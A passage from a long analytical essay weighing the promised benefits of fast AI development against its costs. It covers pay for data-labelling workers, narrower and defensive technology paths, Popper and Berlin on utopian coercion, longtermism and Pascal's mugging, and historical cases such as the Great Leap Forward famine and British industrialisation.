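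Actual help has begun on a much smaller scale. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US started in June with more than $500 million for education and training, and is working first with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, so some of the winners are contributing. But $500 million is about $45 for each of the 11 million workers, or roughly one week of the income loss that Edlich and Slok estimate. RAISE US was not meant to replace wages, and governments could add far more, but almost none of the possible compensation has been provided so far.

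It is also hard to compensate people for jobs they never got. A graduate who sends out 200 applications can't show that AI kept him from getting any particular job, whereas a translator who loses her contract can show what she has lost. A scheme that pays proven victims would miss the graduate. Cheaper training or payments to everyone would reach him more easily.

### The people who label the data

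AI also depends on people who label examples for it to learn from. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine on Kenyan workers who had helped make ChatGPT less offensive. They read descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such material. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, paid them about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Workers told Perrigo that the job had left them with mental scars and that the counselling was inadequate. Sama disputed parts of this account and said that the $12.50 also covered other costs.

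Somebody probably did have to read those passages, because the filter needed examples and it protected millions of users. But the low pay did not make the filter any better. The contracts were worth about $200,000, which paid for about 16,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Paying every worker $10 an hour more would have cost OpenAI about $160,000, at a time when Microsoft was investing billions in the company.

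One contract doesn't represent a whole industry, and some companies now pay doctors and lawyers very well to judge AI's answers. But that shows developers can pay properly when workers are able to refuse. Jin and colleagues argue that companies often hide this kind of labour and present its results as the machine's own intelligence. Customers who don't know these workers exist are unlikely to ask about their pay.

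### Narrower routes to the same goods

The largest harm in dispute is the risk of catastrophe, and a less harmful route would be to improve medicine without building superintelligence. Specialised AI systems that could not conceivably take over the world already help. In 2020, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at MIT trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules and used it to find halicin, an antibiotic that kills several drug-resistant bacteria. In a Swedish trial with 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) found that AI helped radiologists detect 20% more breast cancers while cutting the number of scans they had to read by 44%.

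The case for relying on specialised systems has weakened, however, because general ones now do some of their work. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News. Specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. A protein that binds to its target is also far from being a medicine. But if general models keep improving, a society that allowed only specialised ones might wait longer for cures.

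GPT-6.2 isn't a superintelligence either, so its success also suggests a middle course. Researchers could use general models of roughly today's strength on medical problems while companies held back from building much stronger ones.

How much time this would lose depends on which steps are slow. The drug in the earlier example needs four years in the laboratory and six in trials and approval. If today's tools cut the laboratory work to one year, the drug would take seven years in total. If superintelligence cut it to 0.4 years, the drug would take 6.4 years, about seven months less. The gap would be much larger if superintelligence could also shorten the trials, or find cures that weaker tools would never find.

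Suppose the narrower route takes ten years longer, and that superintelligence would prevent 20 million deaths a year in that time. Taking the narrower route would then mean 200 million more deaths. A 2.5% risk of killing eight billion people also amounts to 200 million expected deaths, so if only deaths count, the narrower route is better whenever it lowers the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points. Someone who expects cured people to live for 1,400 years would accept a higher risk, as in Bostrom's models. Still, advocates of speed can't dismiss a route merely because it is slower.

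### Building the protection first

Another approach changes the order in which technologies arrive. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of a missile shield, whose effect depends on whether it comes before or after many countries deploy long-range missiles. With AI, this could mean developing better vaccines, more secure software and methods for controlling AI systems before building more powerful systems.

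Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, developed a related idea in his essay "My techno-optimism" (2023), partly in response to Andreessen's manifesto. He calls it defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants people to choose its direction, and he favours tools that make defence easier than attack and don't concentrate power. His examples include cleaner indoor air to stop epidemics, software that is harder to break into, and systems that help people judge whether online claims are true.

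Defensive technologies such as air filters would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived, since clean air also helps prevent ordinary flu. But they are often hard to profit from. A company that sells an AI assistant can charge each user, while much of the benefit of filtering a building's air goes to people who don't pay for the filter. Defensive technologies will therefore probably need public money.

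A deeper objection is that nobody can reliably tell defensive technologies from dangerous ones. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that helpful and harmful techniques are too entangled for anyone "to separate the lions from the lambs". Software that finds security flaws for engineers to repair will also find them for thieves. Nielsen adds that brain implants might help people resist a hostile AI but could also be misused in new ways. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be dangerous if a doomsday cult controlled it.

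Von Neumann was too pessimistic if he meant that the distinction is useless. Air filters are hard to turn into weapons, and a vaccine is usually safer than a method for making viruses spread faster. But some threats may have no good defence, and for those, protection can't replace restraint. Buterin, who favours accelerating defence, seems to accept this. In 2025 he suggested that governments should be able to slow AI sharply by cutting the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical time, if milder measures weren't enough.

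### Whether the distant future crowds out help now

Some critics think that the promise of a transformed future does harm by occupying people's minds. Belsunces Gonçalves proposed a way this could happen but did not measure it. O'Sullivan argues more specifically that while politicians debate whether a future AI might end humanity, they overlook Amazon warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm already controls. As evidence, he cites a US executive order that placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models, and a British taskforce that concentrated on extreme risks.

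This shows that governments paid attention to future systems, but it does not show that they would otherwise have done more for warehouse workers. As O'Sullivan acknowledges, the same executive order also dealt with labour and discrimination. The European Union's AI Act regulates present uses as well as future risks.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect on public opinion in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about more than one thing, but much weaker evidence about ministers and funders, who have limited time and fixed budgets. The main experiment also tested warnings,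 and promises may work differently, because people who expect AI to fix a problem have a reason not to work on it themselves, as Schmidt's remark about climate goals shows.

Concern for the future can also get help to people sooner. Gina Raimondo, the former US commerce secretary who runs RAISE US, told Boak that she feared unemployment high enough to "destabilize our country and our democracy". Her forecast helped to raise money for workers in 2026.

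The evidence of crowding out is stronger for equipment than for attention. People can care about two problems at once, but a turbine sent to a data centre in Texas can't also supply a city with power cuts. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA describes a scramble for grid connections, chips and capital.

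## The argument that ideals of a perfect society lead to coercion

Several thinkers who lived through fascism and Stalinism came to distrust the promise of a perfect society. They thought people who set out to build one would end up coercing anyone who disagreed, even if they began with the best intentions. The philosopher Karl Popper tried to show why in *Utopia and Violence*, a talk he gave in Brussels in June 1947.

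### From a plan to violence

Popper starts with reasoning that he thinks many people accept without seeing where it leads. An action is rational only in relation to some end, so it seems that a rational government must first decide what the ideal society is and then plan a path to it. He calls this approach Utopianism, and argues that it leads to violence in five steps:

1. Science can't determine which society is ideal. Physics can tell people how to build a plough or an atomic bomb, but not whether they should.
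2. People will therefore disagree about the ideal, and argument won't always settle the matter, any more than it settles religious disputes.
3. A government can't follow its plan until it has chosen one ideal, so it must win over or crush the people who want another.
4. The path is long, and people's ideas change in times of upheaval. If the aim changes halfway, the steps already taken may lead away from the new one.
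5. To prevent such changes, the government has to suppress criticism for as long as the work lasts.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper also thought large social changes always have unforeseen effects. Planners who have silenced their critics don't hear about these effects in time to correct them, which is part of what went wrong in China's Great Leap Forward.

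The fifth step doesn't always follow. American campaigners demanded the vote for women at Seneca Falls in 1848, and the Constitution guaranteed it in 1920. They kept the same aim for 72 years without silencing anyone, because they persuaded each new generation to share it. Popper could answer that this was a single reform, whereas the parts of a planned society depend on one another. His argument is much stronger against plans to redesign a whole society at once than against single reforms.

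The third step assumes that different ideals can't coexist. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* ends with Nozick proposing a framework in which people could found, join and leave many kinds of community. If superintelligence made the world rich, monks, farmers and people who spent their days in virtual worlds might all live as they liked. But no community could opt out of the decision about who controls the most powerful AI. Grba (2025) complains in *Insidious Imaginaries* that the tech community tacitly assumes human values are compatible enough to turn into straightforward ethical rules for AI. If those values aren't compatible enough, somebody has to choose whose values the AI follows, and the conflict Popper described returns.

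Popper's fourth step depends on the path being long. If superintelligence were five years away, its developers would only have to finish before their opponents could organise, rather than spend decades stopping people from changing their minds. That would avoid the long tyranny he feared, but it would give people no time to find out they had wanted the wrong thing, and lock-in could make the mistake permanent.

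### Removing concrete evils

Popper argues that politics should remove concrete evils rather than pursue an ideal. He suggests fighting poverty with a guaranteed minimum income, and disease with hospitals and medical schools. He thinks people can agree about evils fairly easily because those who suffer from them can describe them to everyone else, whereas nobody has lived in the ideal society.

Someone who wants superintelligence soon could endorse this advice. Cancer and dementia are concrete evils, and a person can want to cure them without having any opinion about the ideal society. Popper doesn't object to ambitious aims either. He points out that people achieved civil peace without tyranny after others had declared it impossible, and he saw no reason why an international police force shouldn't be just as successful against wars.

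However, Popper wants people to fight evils such as disease "by direct means". A hospital treats patients, whereas a superintelligence might one day find cures if its developers manage to build and control it. The distinction between direct and indirect means isn't sharp, since a new medical school also takes time to benefit patients. But a city can see within a few years whether the school is producing good doctors, and can change it if not. In this approach, which Popper called piecemeal social engineering, reformers alter one institution at a time, look at the results and adjust.

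Some AI development follows Popper's rule of making small changes and learning from the mistakes. OpenAI has defended releasing its models one after another as a way to learn from mistakes while they are still small. A hospital that tries out an AI tool for reading scans does much the same. But nobody could learn from a launch that killed everyone, so the rule strongly supports medical AI and gives very little support to a single irreversible step.

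Critics of worries about extinction can't simply use Popper's rule to dismiss those worries, though. He began the same talk by warning that the new weapons might destroy civilisation, perhaps within ten years of the war. He may therefore have counted extinction as a concrete evil, even though nobody has experienced it.

The rule also fails as a complete account of morality. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that if only misery counted, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would have a duty to use it. Popper meant the rule as a guide for public policy, and he surely didn't want this result. But avoiding it requires giving some weight to the good things in people's lives, and then the size of a promised future can matter again.

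### Sacrifices for a distant goal

Popper also argues that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations", no matter how happy the later generations would be or how many of them would benefit. Any principle that sacrificed this generation for the next would also sacrifice the next for the one after it. This argument would hold even if Utopianism never led to violence.

Suppose a fund doubles in value every generation, and people can spend it only once. Each generation can do twice as much good by leaving the fund to the next. If every generation does this, the fund is never spent and nobody benefits. The example shows that always putting the future first is self-defeating, but it doesn't rule out a single sacrifice that pays off at a definite time.

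The Russian radical Alexander Herzen had made a similar complaint a century earlier in *From the Other Shore*, written around the failed revolutions of 1848. Maden (2023), in *Isaiah Berlin On Why the Pursuit of the Ideal is Dangerous*, quotes a passage that compares living people to caryatids, carved figures used as columns, holding up a floor on which others will one day dance. Herzen wrote that an infinitely remote goal is "no goal, only a deception". He wanted a closer goal, such as the worker's wage or pleasure in the work itself.

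Altman's "few thousand days" isn't infinitely remote, and many people alive now would see the results if he were right. Herzen's complaint applies much better to the settlement of distant galaxies. It would also apply if promised cures kept being postponed because a new model was always needed first.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1988) took up Herzen's theme in *On the pursuit of the ideal*, arguing that genuine values conflict, so a perfect society is impossible even in theory. People can't have complete liberty together with complete equality, or perfect justice together with unlimited mercy. A superintelligence couldn't remove these conflicts, because doing so is logically impossible. But premise 1 requires only a very good future. A world without malaria would be better than this one, even though liberty and equality would still conflict.

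Berlin also argued that people who make sacrifices for a distant ideal can be certain only of the deaths, while the ideal remains unrealized. He thought such sacrifices become habitual, writing that "the eggs are broken, and the habit of breaking them grows."

Expected value already allows for uncertainty, so uncertainty alone doesn't make a sacrifice wrong. Suppose each attempt to reach some goal kills 100 people and has a 10% chance of saving 2,000. The expected gain is 0.1 × 2,000 − 100 = 100 lives, even though nine in ten attempts kill people without saving anyone. But suppose the planners are too optimistic, and the true chance is 3%. Each attempt then loses 40 lives on average. If they keep going until they succeed, they will need about 33 attempts and kill some 3,300 people to save 2,000. Unless they lower their estimate as the failures mount, they will judge every one of those attempts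 worthwhile, so people who think they are being careful can make a habit of sacrificing others.

Advocates of speed can use Berlin's point to support their own side by arguing that deaths from disease are also certain, while an AI catastrophe is speculative. They are right that the deaths are certain, but their argument depends on how many of them haste would prevent, which is uncertain.

Berlin did allow coercion for short-term goals if people were desperate enough and the measures were necessary. An epidemic might qualify. Whether the present death rate from cancer qualifies depends largely on whether there is a less dangerous way to find the cures.

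*The Invisible Future*, a 2025 blog post, disputes whether Herzen shared Berlin's views at all. It points out that a character in a dialogue speaks the line about caryatids, and that the same character welcomes a revolution in which "the innocent and the guilty will perish side by side". Elsewhere in the book, Herzen admits that he can't describe the socialism he hopes for, and compares its supporters to Columbus, who sailed without knowing what he would find. The post objects that people who can't describe their destination can't tell whether they are getting closer to it, and have no right to demand sacrifices on the way.

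Some transition narratives avoid Popper's argument by having no blueprint. The young Yudkowsky thought it futile to discuss life after the Singularity, and Andreessen promises progress without an end state. Such views don't require suppressing rival blueprints, but they give people no way to check whether the sacrifices are working. Amodei's list of cures is easier to test, because people can count cancer deaths.

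### Trotsky and Dewey on ends and means

Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army and was in exile from Stalin's Soviet Union, thought that critics of revolutionary violence misunderstood how ends relate to means. In *The Questions of Wendelin Thomas*, Trotsky (1937) wrote to a former communist deputy who believed that Stalinism had grown out of Bolshevism. Trotsky defended the formula that the end justifies the means, because he thought no means was good or bad in itself. But he denied that it permitted everything, since he thought some means, such as treachery, could never help to liberate mankind.

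He developed the argument a year later in his pamphlet *Their Morals and Ours*. He wrote that an end also needs justification, and that it is justified if it increases people's power over nature and abolishes their power over one another. In an extract printed in Workers Vanguard's *On Revolutionary Morality* (2006), he rules out means that set workers against other workers, replace their confidence in themselves with worship of leaders, or try to make the masses happy without their participation. The last condition would be a problem for a few companies that hoped to make everyone happy with a technology most people had no part in choosing.

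In practice, Trotsky's exclusions still allowed a great deal of coercion. During the civil war, in an order now headed *Holding Families of Officers Hostage*, he had told his staff to prepare to arrest the families of officers who defected. He also defended crushing the rebellion at the Kronstadt naval base in 1921. The sailors had demanded free elections to the soviets, but Trotsky told Thomas that their victory could only have brought counter-revolution, whatever their ideas.

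The American philosopher John Dewey had chaired the commission that investigated Stalin's charges against Trotsky. In *On Their Morals and Ours*, Dewey (1938) agreed with Trotsky that only consequences can justify a means, but objected that Trotsky didn't examine those consequences. Dewey distinguished the end people have in view from the results their actions produce. A person may sincerely aim at liberation and bring about something else, so having that aim doesn't show that the means are justified.

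According to Dewey, Trotsky should have looked at every way of liberating people and asked what each would lead to. Instead, he deduced the means from a supposed law of history, the class struggle. Dewey compared him to a physician who derives the only permissible treatment from a law of biology and sees no need for further examination.

Someone using Trotsky's method could overlook how a measure adopted to protect the revolution would help shape the state it produced. In the same month as the Kronstadt rebellion, the Communist Party banned organised factions among its own members. Its leaders presented the ban as a way to keep the revolution united in a dangerous time. Stalin later used it against his opponents, including Trotsky.

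Dewey's test applies to premise 4. Someone who infers from decades of faster computing that superintelligence is the only way to cure cancer has deduced the means from a trend, without comparing superintelligence with specialised AI or better clinical trials. The test also applies to a campaigner who wants a pause because its purpose is safety.

### When the future dwarfs the present

The modern version of this dispute concerns longtermism, the view that effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to defend longtermism, now thinks it may be the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. Torres's 2021 Current Affairs essay, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, argues that an enormous imagined future makes present suffering look trivial and could excuse atrocities.

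Torres takes an example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. If 10<sup>14</sup> people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves, in expectation,

10<sup>14</sup> × 0.00000001 = 1,000,000 lives.

Torres imagines two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that reduces the risk by this tiny amount. On these figures, the two are equally good. With the larger population estimates in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", the second button would be far better. Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of a recoverable collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

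Singer (2021), in *The Hinge of History*, raised the same worry. He is a utilitarian, so he doesn't object to adding up benefits or counting distant people equally. But he warned that treating extinction as the overriding concern can make other problems seem almost insignificant and justify almost anything that improves the odds of survival. He compared this to how Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes. He didn't suggest that today's longtermists would approve of atrocities, but pointed out that Marx hadn't foreseen a regime that would terrorise people in his name either.

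The comparison shows that a founder's good character is a poor safeguard, so a principle has to be safe even when people take it literally. It doesn't show that longtermism is false, since people have committed crimes in the name of many true and decent ideas.

Singer recommends reducing existential risk in ways that also help people now, such as improving education and helping people escape poverty. Prindle Institute (2022) offers this as an answer to the charge of fanaticism, because more just societies may respond better to future crises. That may often be true, but the best policy for the next decade is very unlikely to always be the best for the next million years too, and longtermists still have to choose when the two differ.

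The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres later extended this criticism to seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, for which they coined the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that the values behind much of the effort to build human-level AI come from the twentieth-century eugenics movement, and that developers use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

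An idea's origins don't show that it is false, and seven movements may not share the same motives. Farsight notes that effective accelerationists and effective altruists both believe technology could either fulfil or destroy humanity's long-term potential, but one group wants to go faster and the other slower. So sharing that belief doesn't determine what people will do. The charge about accountability is more useful, because one can check whether a company that promises to benefit humanity lets outsiders inspect its systems.

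### What the theory implies and what its holders accept

Defenders of longtermism reply that Torres attacks its most extreme form. Longtermists can care about preventing extinction without counting trillions of simulated people or believing that more people are always better. A conservative, for example, might care because extinction would end everything earlier generations built. The argument doesn't have to rely on tiny probabilities either. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. Even counting only people alive today, a treaty that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation.

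This answers Torres's first charge fairly well. The second is harder to answer, as an example from Häggström's *Here Be Dragons* (2016) shows. In it, the head of the CIA tells the US president that an unidentified madman somewhere in Germany has a one in a million chance of destroying humanity. If 10<sup>14</sup> people are still to come, the threat amounts to 100 million expected deaths. Germany has about 84 million inhabitants, so a president who only compared these two numbers would bomb the whole country.

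No prominent longtermist would recommend a nuclear attack on Germany. One reason is that it would probably raise the risk of human extinction by far more than one in a million. That is a good reason, but it depends on the attack being that dangerous. If the attack carried no further danger, a consequentialist who added up lives in this way would have to approve of it.

Another reason is that longtermists can accept side constraints. MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people should respect constraints against harming others even when trying to improve the long-term future. In 2013, Bostrom called his principle of minimising existential risk a rule of thumb and acknowledged other moral ends. But as Torres points out, Bostrom has also kept preventive violence and global surveillance among the options for averting catastrophe. And a constraint that can be overridden when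 enough lives are at stake offers little protection if that number may be 10<sup>23</sup>.

Torres is right about what follows from adding up lives without limit, but wrong to assume that everyone who worries about the long-term future accepts it. Longtermists who reject the conclusion should be able to name the principle that rules it out. A government in an emergency might find it much easier to argue away the objection that coercion would backfire than the objection that it would be wrong.

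Ord's answer to Popper is the long reflection, a period in which he suggests that humanity, once safe from existential risk, should take a long time to discuss what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible. People might decide never to leave Earth or alter their biology, and this needn't count as a failure. There is no blueprint to impose because nobody fixes the ideal in advance.

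The proposal removes Popper's first worry but not all of them. During the reflection, someone would have to stop impatient groups, perhaps for centuries, from settling other solar systems or redesigning themselves. An authority strong enough to do that could also suppress the discussion it was protecting. Humanity would also have to survive the arrival of superintelligence before the long reflection could begin, so the proposal offers little guidance about the next few years.

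### Distrusting one's own good reasons

In "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)" (2008), Yudkowsky offered consequentialists a reason to obey moral rules even when breaking them seems to do more good. He argued that evolution gave people a tendency to seek power and to believe sincerely that their reasons for seeking it are noble. A revolutionary may honestly think he will rule better than the tyrant he overthrows, and then behave the same way. So people who conclude that they should cheat or kill for the greater good have evidence that their reasoning has gone wrong.

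Yudkowsky admitted that a mind without this weakness might be right to kill one person to save five. He refused to conclude the same for himself, because he thought no human could be as certain of the facts as philosophers stipulate in such examples.

Suppose people who decide that a killing would save five lives are right only one time in ten. Each killing then saves 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 lives on average and ends one, so an absolute rule against killing results in fewer deaths. The killings would save more lives than they end only if these people were right more than 20% of the time.

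But this kind of distrust carries less weight as the promised benefit grows. Suppose killing one person would save 60 million by bringing cures forward, if the reasoning is right. The expected number of lives saved is then greater than one as long as the reasoning has more than a one in 60 million chance of being right, and nearly all arguments have a better chance than that.

A better reply is that the harm a mistake can do also grows with the stakes. Someone who sabotages a laboratory to prevent an AI catastrophe might instead start a war or discredit the people working on safety. If being wrong raises the risk of extinction by as much as being right would lower it, the act makes sense only if the reasoning is more likely to be right than wrong, however many future lives are at stake. The reasoning behind a violent plan that its author can't discuss with anyone probably doesn't meet that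 standard.

Yudkowsky's later proposals show how hard it is to draw the line. In Time magazine in 2023, he called for an international ban on large AI training runs and said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His critics took this as proof that fear of extinction leads to violence. He can answer that governments enforcing a public treaty differ from one person acting on a private calculation, because other people can examine the governments' reasons beforehand. That is true, but a strike on a country with nuclear weapons could itself cause a catastrophe.

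The rule also gives no guidance on much of what AI companies do. It clearly forbids lying to regulators about a dangerous model for the sake of a future cure, but it is less helpful for a launch that executives believe has a 5% chance of disaster, since they may see the launch as ordinary business and not notice they are breaking a moral rule.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Reasoning about very large numbers can cause difficulties even for someone who harms nobody. Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's later version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to reward him. Suppose Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10<sup>16</sup>. If the mugger offers 10<sup>18</sup> happy days, the expected return on handing over the wallet is 100 happy days. If Pascal becomes more sceptical,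 the mugger can raise the offer.

Most people are sure that Pascal should keep his wallet, but it is hard to say why. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas give an example in which you are about to die and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. You can exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then exchange that for a slightly smaller chance of 100 years, and so on. After 50,000 exchanges, you have a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years, but the chance that it works is 0.999<sup>50,000</sup>, or about one in 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Each exchange looked sensible, but together they have made you give up a certain year of life, and you will almost certainly die now.

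Someone who wants to avoid this result has to refuse an exchange somewhere. One way is to ignore any chance below, say, one in a million, but that cutoff would have to apply to repeated risks taken together, not to each one separately. The chance that a seat belt will save your life on a single short drive is below one in a million, yet wearing one is sensible because the chances add up over a lifetime of drives. A limit on AI risk likewise has to cover all releases together.

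Another way is to give value a ceiling, so that the mugger's later offers add almost nothing. This also has a drawback, because saving another billion people would hardly matter in a universe already close to the ceiling.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a third response, which is to doubt claims more as the number of people at stake rises. Very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of 10<sup>23</sup> others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should suspect a mistake. If the probability falls in proportion to the number affected, a promise of *N* lives with a probability of 1/*N* is always worth one life in expectation, so bigger promises no longer outweigh smaller ones. But taken strictly, this would require people whose choices really were unusually important, such as the physicists at the Trinity test, to dismiss even excellent evidence of that importance.

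Large probabilities can lead to a similar trap if someone accepts the same gamble repeatedly. In 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who funded longtermist causes, about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing, provided that the second Earth doubled the total value. Each round raises the expected value by 2%. After ten rounds, the expected value is about 22% higher, but the chance that anything still exists is about one in 840. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. That doesn't prove that his philosophy caused the crime, but someone willing to take such gambles is poorly suited to managing other people's money.

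Much of the debate about AI doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. A 10% chance of catastrophe means 800 million expected deaths among people alive now, so someone who accepts that estimate can take the risk very seriously and still reject Pascal's mugger. Tiny probabilities do matter to arguments that compare a single donation with 10<sup>23</sup> future lives, or that treat an hour's delay in settling space as a disaster. Waiting an extra hour may have one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of ruining the whole future, but so, perhaps, does moving an hour too fast. Nobody can tell which chance is larger, and with enough future lives at stake, either could outweigh the lives of everyone alive now.

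## Three past transitions: what was promised, who paid, what followed

Historians can compare earlier promises of abundance with what followed, though nobody can observe how an hour's delay today would affect the universe in a billion years. China's Great Leap Forward, the industrialisation of Britain and the arrival of driverless cars differ in how certain the benefit was, how soon it came and who was harmed.

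### The Great Leap Forward

In November 1957, Mao Zedong said that China could overtake Britain in steel production within 15 years. He tried to reach that goal through the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958 and gathered peasants into huge communes and put far more labour into industry. One slogan promised ten thousand years of happiness in return for three years of hard struggle.

An, Li and Yang, in *China's Great Leap Forward or Backward*, write that the government expected collective farming to raise harvests enormously. It therefore moved resources from farming to industry and demanded more grain from the peasants. Harvests fell instead, and the peasants no longer had enough food to work as hard as before.

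By then the government controlled all the country's food. It banned private stores of grain, fed peasants in communal kitchens and stopped them from moving elsewhere. After each autumn harvest, it collected grain to feed the cities, fill its reserves and pay for foreign industrial equipment.

Meng, Qian and Yared calculate in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2015) that even after these collections, the countryside as a whole kept almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass starvation. They also find that death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person, but only during the famine.

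Their explanation is that officials set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from the more productive regions. Suppose officials expect 400 kg of grain per person in a fertile region and 300 kg in a poorer one, and plan to leave everyone 250 kg. They set the quotas at 150 kg and 50 kg per person. If the harvest then falls by a quarter in both regions, the fertile one produces 300 kg per person and the poorer one 225 kg. Officials still collect the full quotas, so people in the fertile region are left with less grain than people in the poorer one, 150 kg each compared with 175 kg.

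Meng and colleagues estimate that this system accounts for 32% to 43% of the deaths. False reporting made things worse. The government reported 375 million tons of grain in one year when farmers had produced only about 200 million, according to a reference article from EBSCO. A planner who took a quarter of the reported harvest would have taken almost half of the actual one. The central government later blamed local leaders for the exaggeration, but quotas based on past harvests would have taken too much after a bad one even if every local leader had been honest.

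Local leaders had reasons to exaggerate. The encyclopedia article *Great Leap Forward* says they competed to exceed their quotas because they feared campaigns against "rightists", while more senior officials didn't dare report the disaster. In July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap in a letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and began another campaign against rightists. That autumn the government again took too much grain. Critics stayed silent through the worst winter of the famine, and deaths peaked the following spring. Popper had warned that planners who silence their critics would miss their own mistakes.

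Estimates of the deaths range from 16.5 million to 45 million, partly because nobody knows how many people would have died in normal years. Official figures imply about 15 million extra deaths if the death rate recorded for 1957 is right and would have continued. The demographer Judith Banister assumed that officials had failed to record many deaths, both in 1957 and during the famine, and estimated 30 million.

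Another approach compares China's population in 1962 with what it would have been had it kept growing normally. The Cato Institute's *There’s a mystery in China that’s decades old* puts the gap at about 52 million people. That includes babies who were never born, and excluding them leaves 36 million deaths. The historian Frank Dikötter estimates 45 million. He also stresses that many of the deaths were violent, and ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* describes officials beating people to death for supposedly hoarding grain or for trying to escape to the cities. Officials used this violence deliberately to enforce the plan.

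Industrial growth didn't require the famine. China exported about 9.6 million tons of grain during the Great Leap Forward, enough to feed at least 16 million people for three years, and also held reserves. It could have stopped exporting, opened the reserves and started importing food much sooner. The countryside had enough food, so the bad weather that the government blamed can't explain why people starved, although it did reduce the harvests. In 1962, the leadership handed control of farm work back to small teams. China eventually became an industrial power, but its fastest growth began after 1978, when the government was dismantling the communes.

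### British industrialisation

No government planned Britain's industrial revolution, and nobody told workers when they would be rich. The nearest thing to a promise came from economists such as Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that the division of labour could bring a "universal opulence" that reached even the poorest people. He was right in the long run, but most of the people who worked in the early mills died before that wealth reached the poor.

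In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) finds that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, meaning what wages could buy, rose by only 12%. If wages had kept up with output, workers in 1840 would have earned about 30% more. Allen named this gap after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as the gap was starting to close. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

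Allen thinks the pause was part of how growth happened. New machines made capital more valuable, so the profit rate roughly doubled. Factory owners saved and invested much of their profits. Once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages rose along with output. If he is right, paying workers more in 1820 would have meant fewer factories in 1840.

This is the best historical argument that a transition's harms were necessary, but it depends on a model in which only property owners save. Some of the hardship also had causes that industrialization did not require. The wars with France raised food prices, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. Allen suspects that these had little to do with the overall pattern. Even so, the hunger caused by a law protecting landowners did not help pay for steam engines.

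Economic historians also disagree about how long the pause lasted and whether it happened at all. Allen's 12% comes from an index by Charles Feinstein. For the same 60 years, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that real wages rose by 35%, and Gregory Clark estimates 46.5%, which would mean wages kept up with output.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, sees no good reason to prefer the two higher estimates, but he thinks the gap was much smaller than Allen's figures suggest. In newer data, output per worker rose by about 38%, not 46%. Crafts also finds that workers' share of national income rose slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44%.

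They can disagree about this while using the same money wages because they adjust for different prices. Suppose a mill worker earns ten shillings a week, and the price of cloth halves while bread stays the same. Her employer now has to sell twice as much cloth to pay her, so her share of the mill's income may be rising. But if she spends her wages on bread, she is no better off. Crafts argues that wages should be adjusted for the price of what workers produce when measuring how national income is divided, and for the price of what they buy when measuring living standards.

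He also points out that Britain's population was growing about three times as fast as before 1770. Under the pattern of earlier centuries, that would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, but they rose by about 12%. On this account, the average worker sacrificed little for later generations because there was little economic growth to share. If so, the industrial revolution is a weaker example of mass sacrifice, and therefore of mass sacrifice that benefited later generations.

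British wage data leave out some of the people who were harmed most. Enslaved people in the American South grew most of the cotton for Britain's mills. The mills didn't need slavery to get their cotton. By 1880, after abolition, the South was growing more cotton than it had in 1860, though often under harsh contracts with landowners.

### Handloom weavers and the Factory Acts

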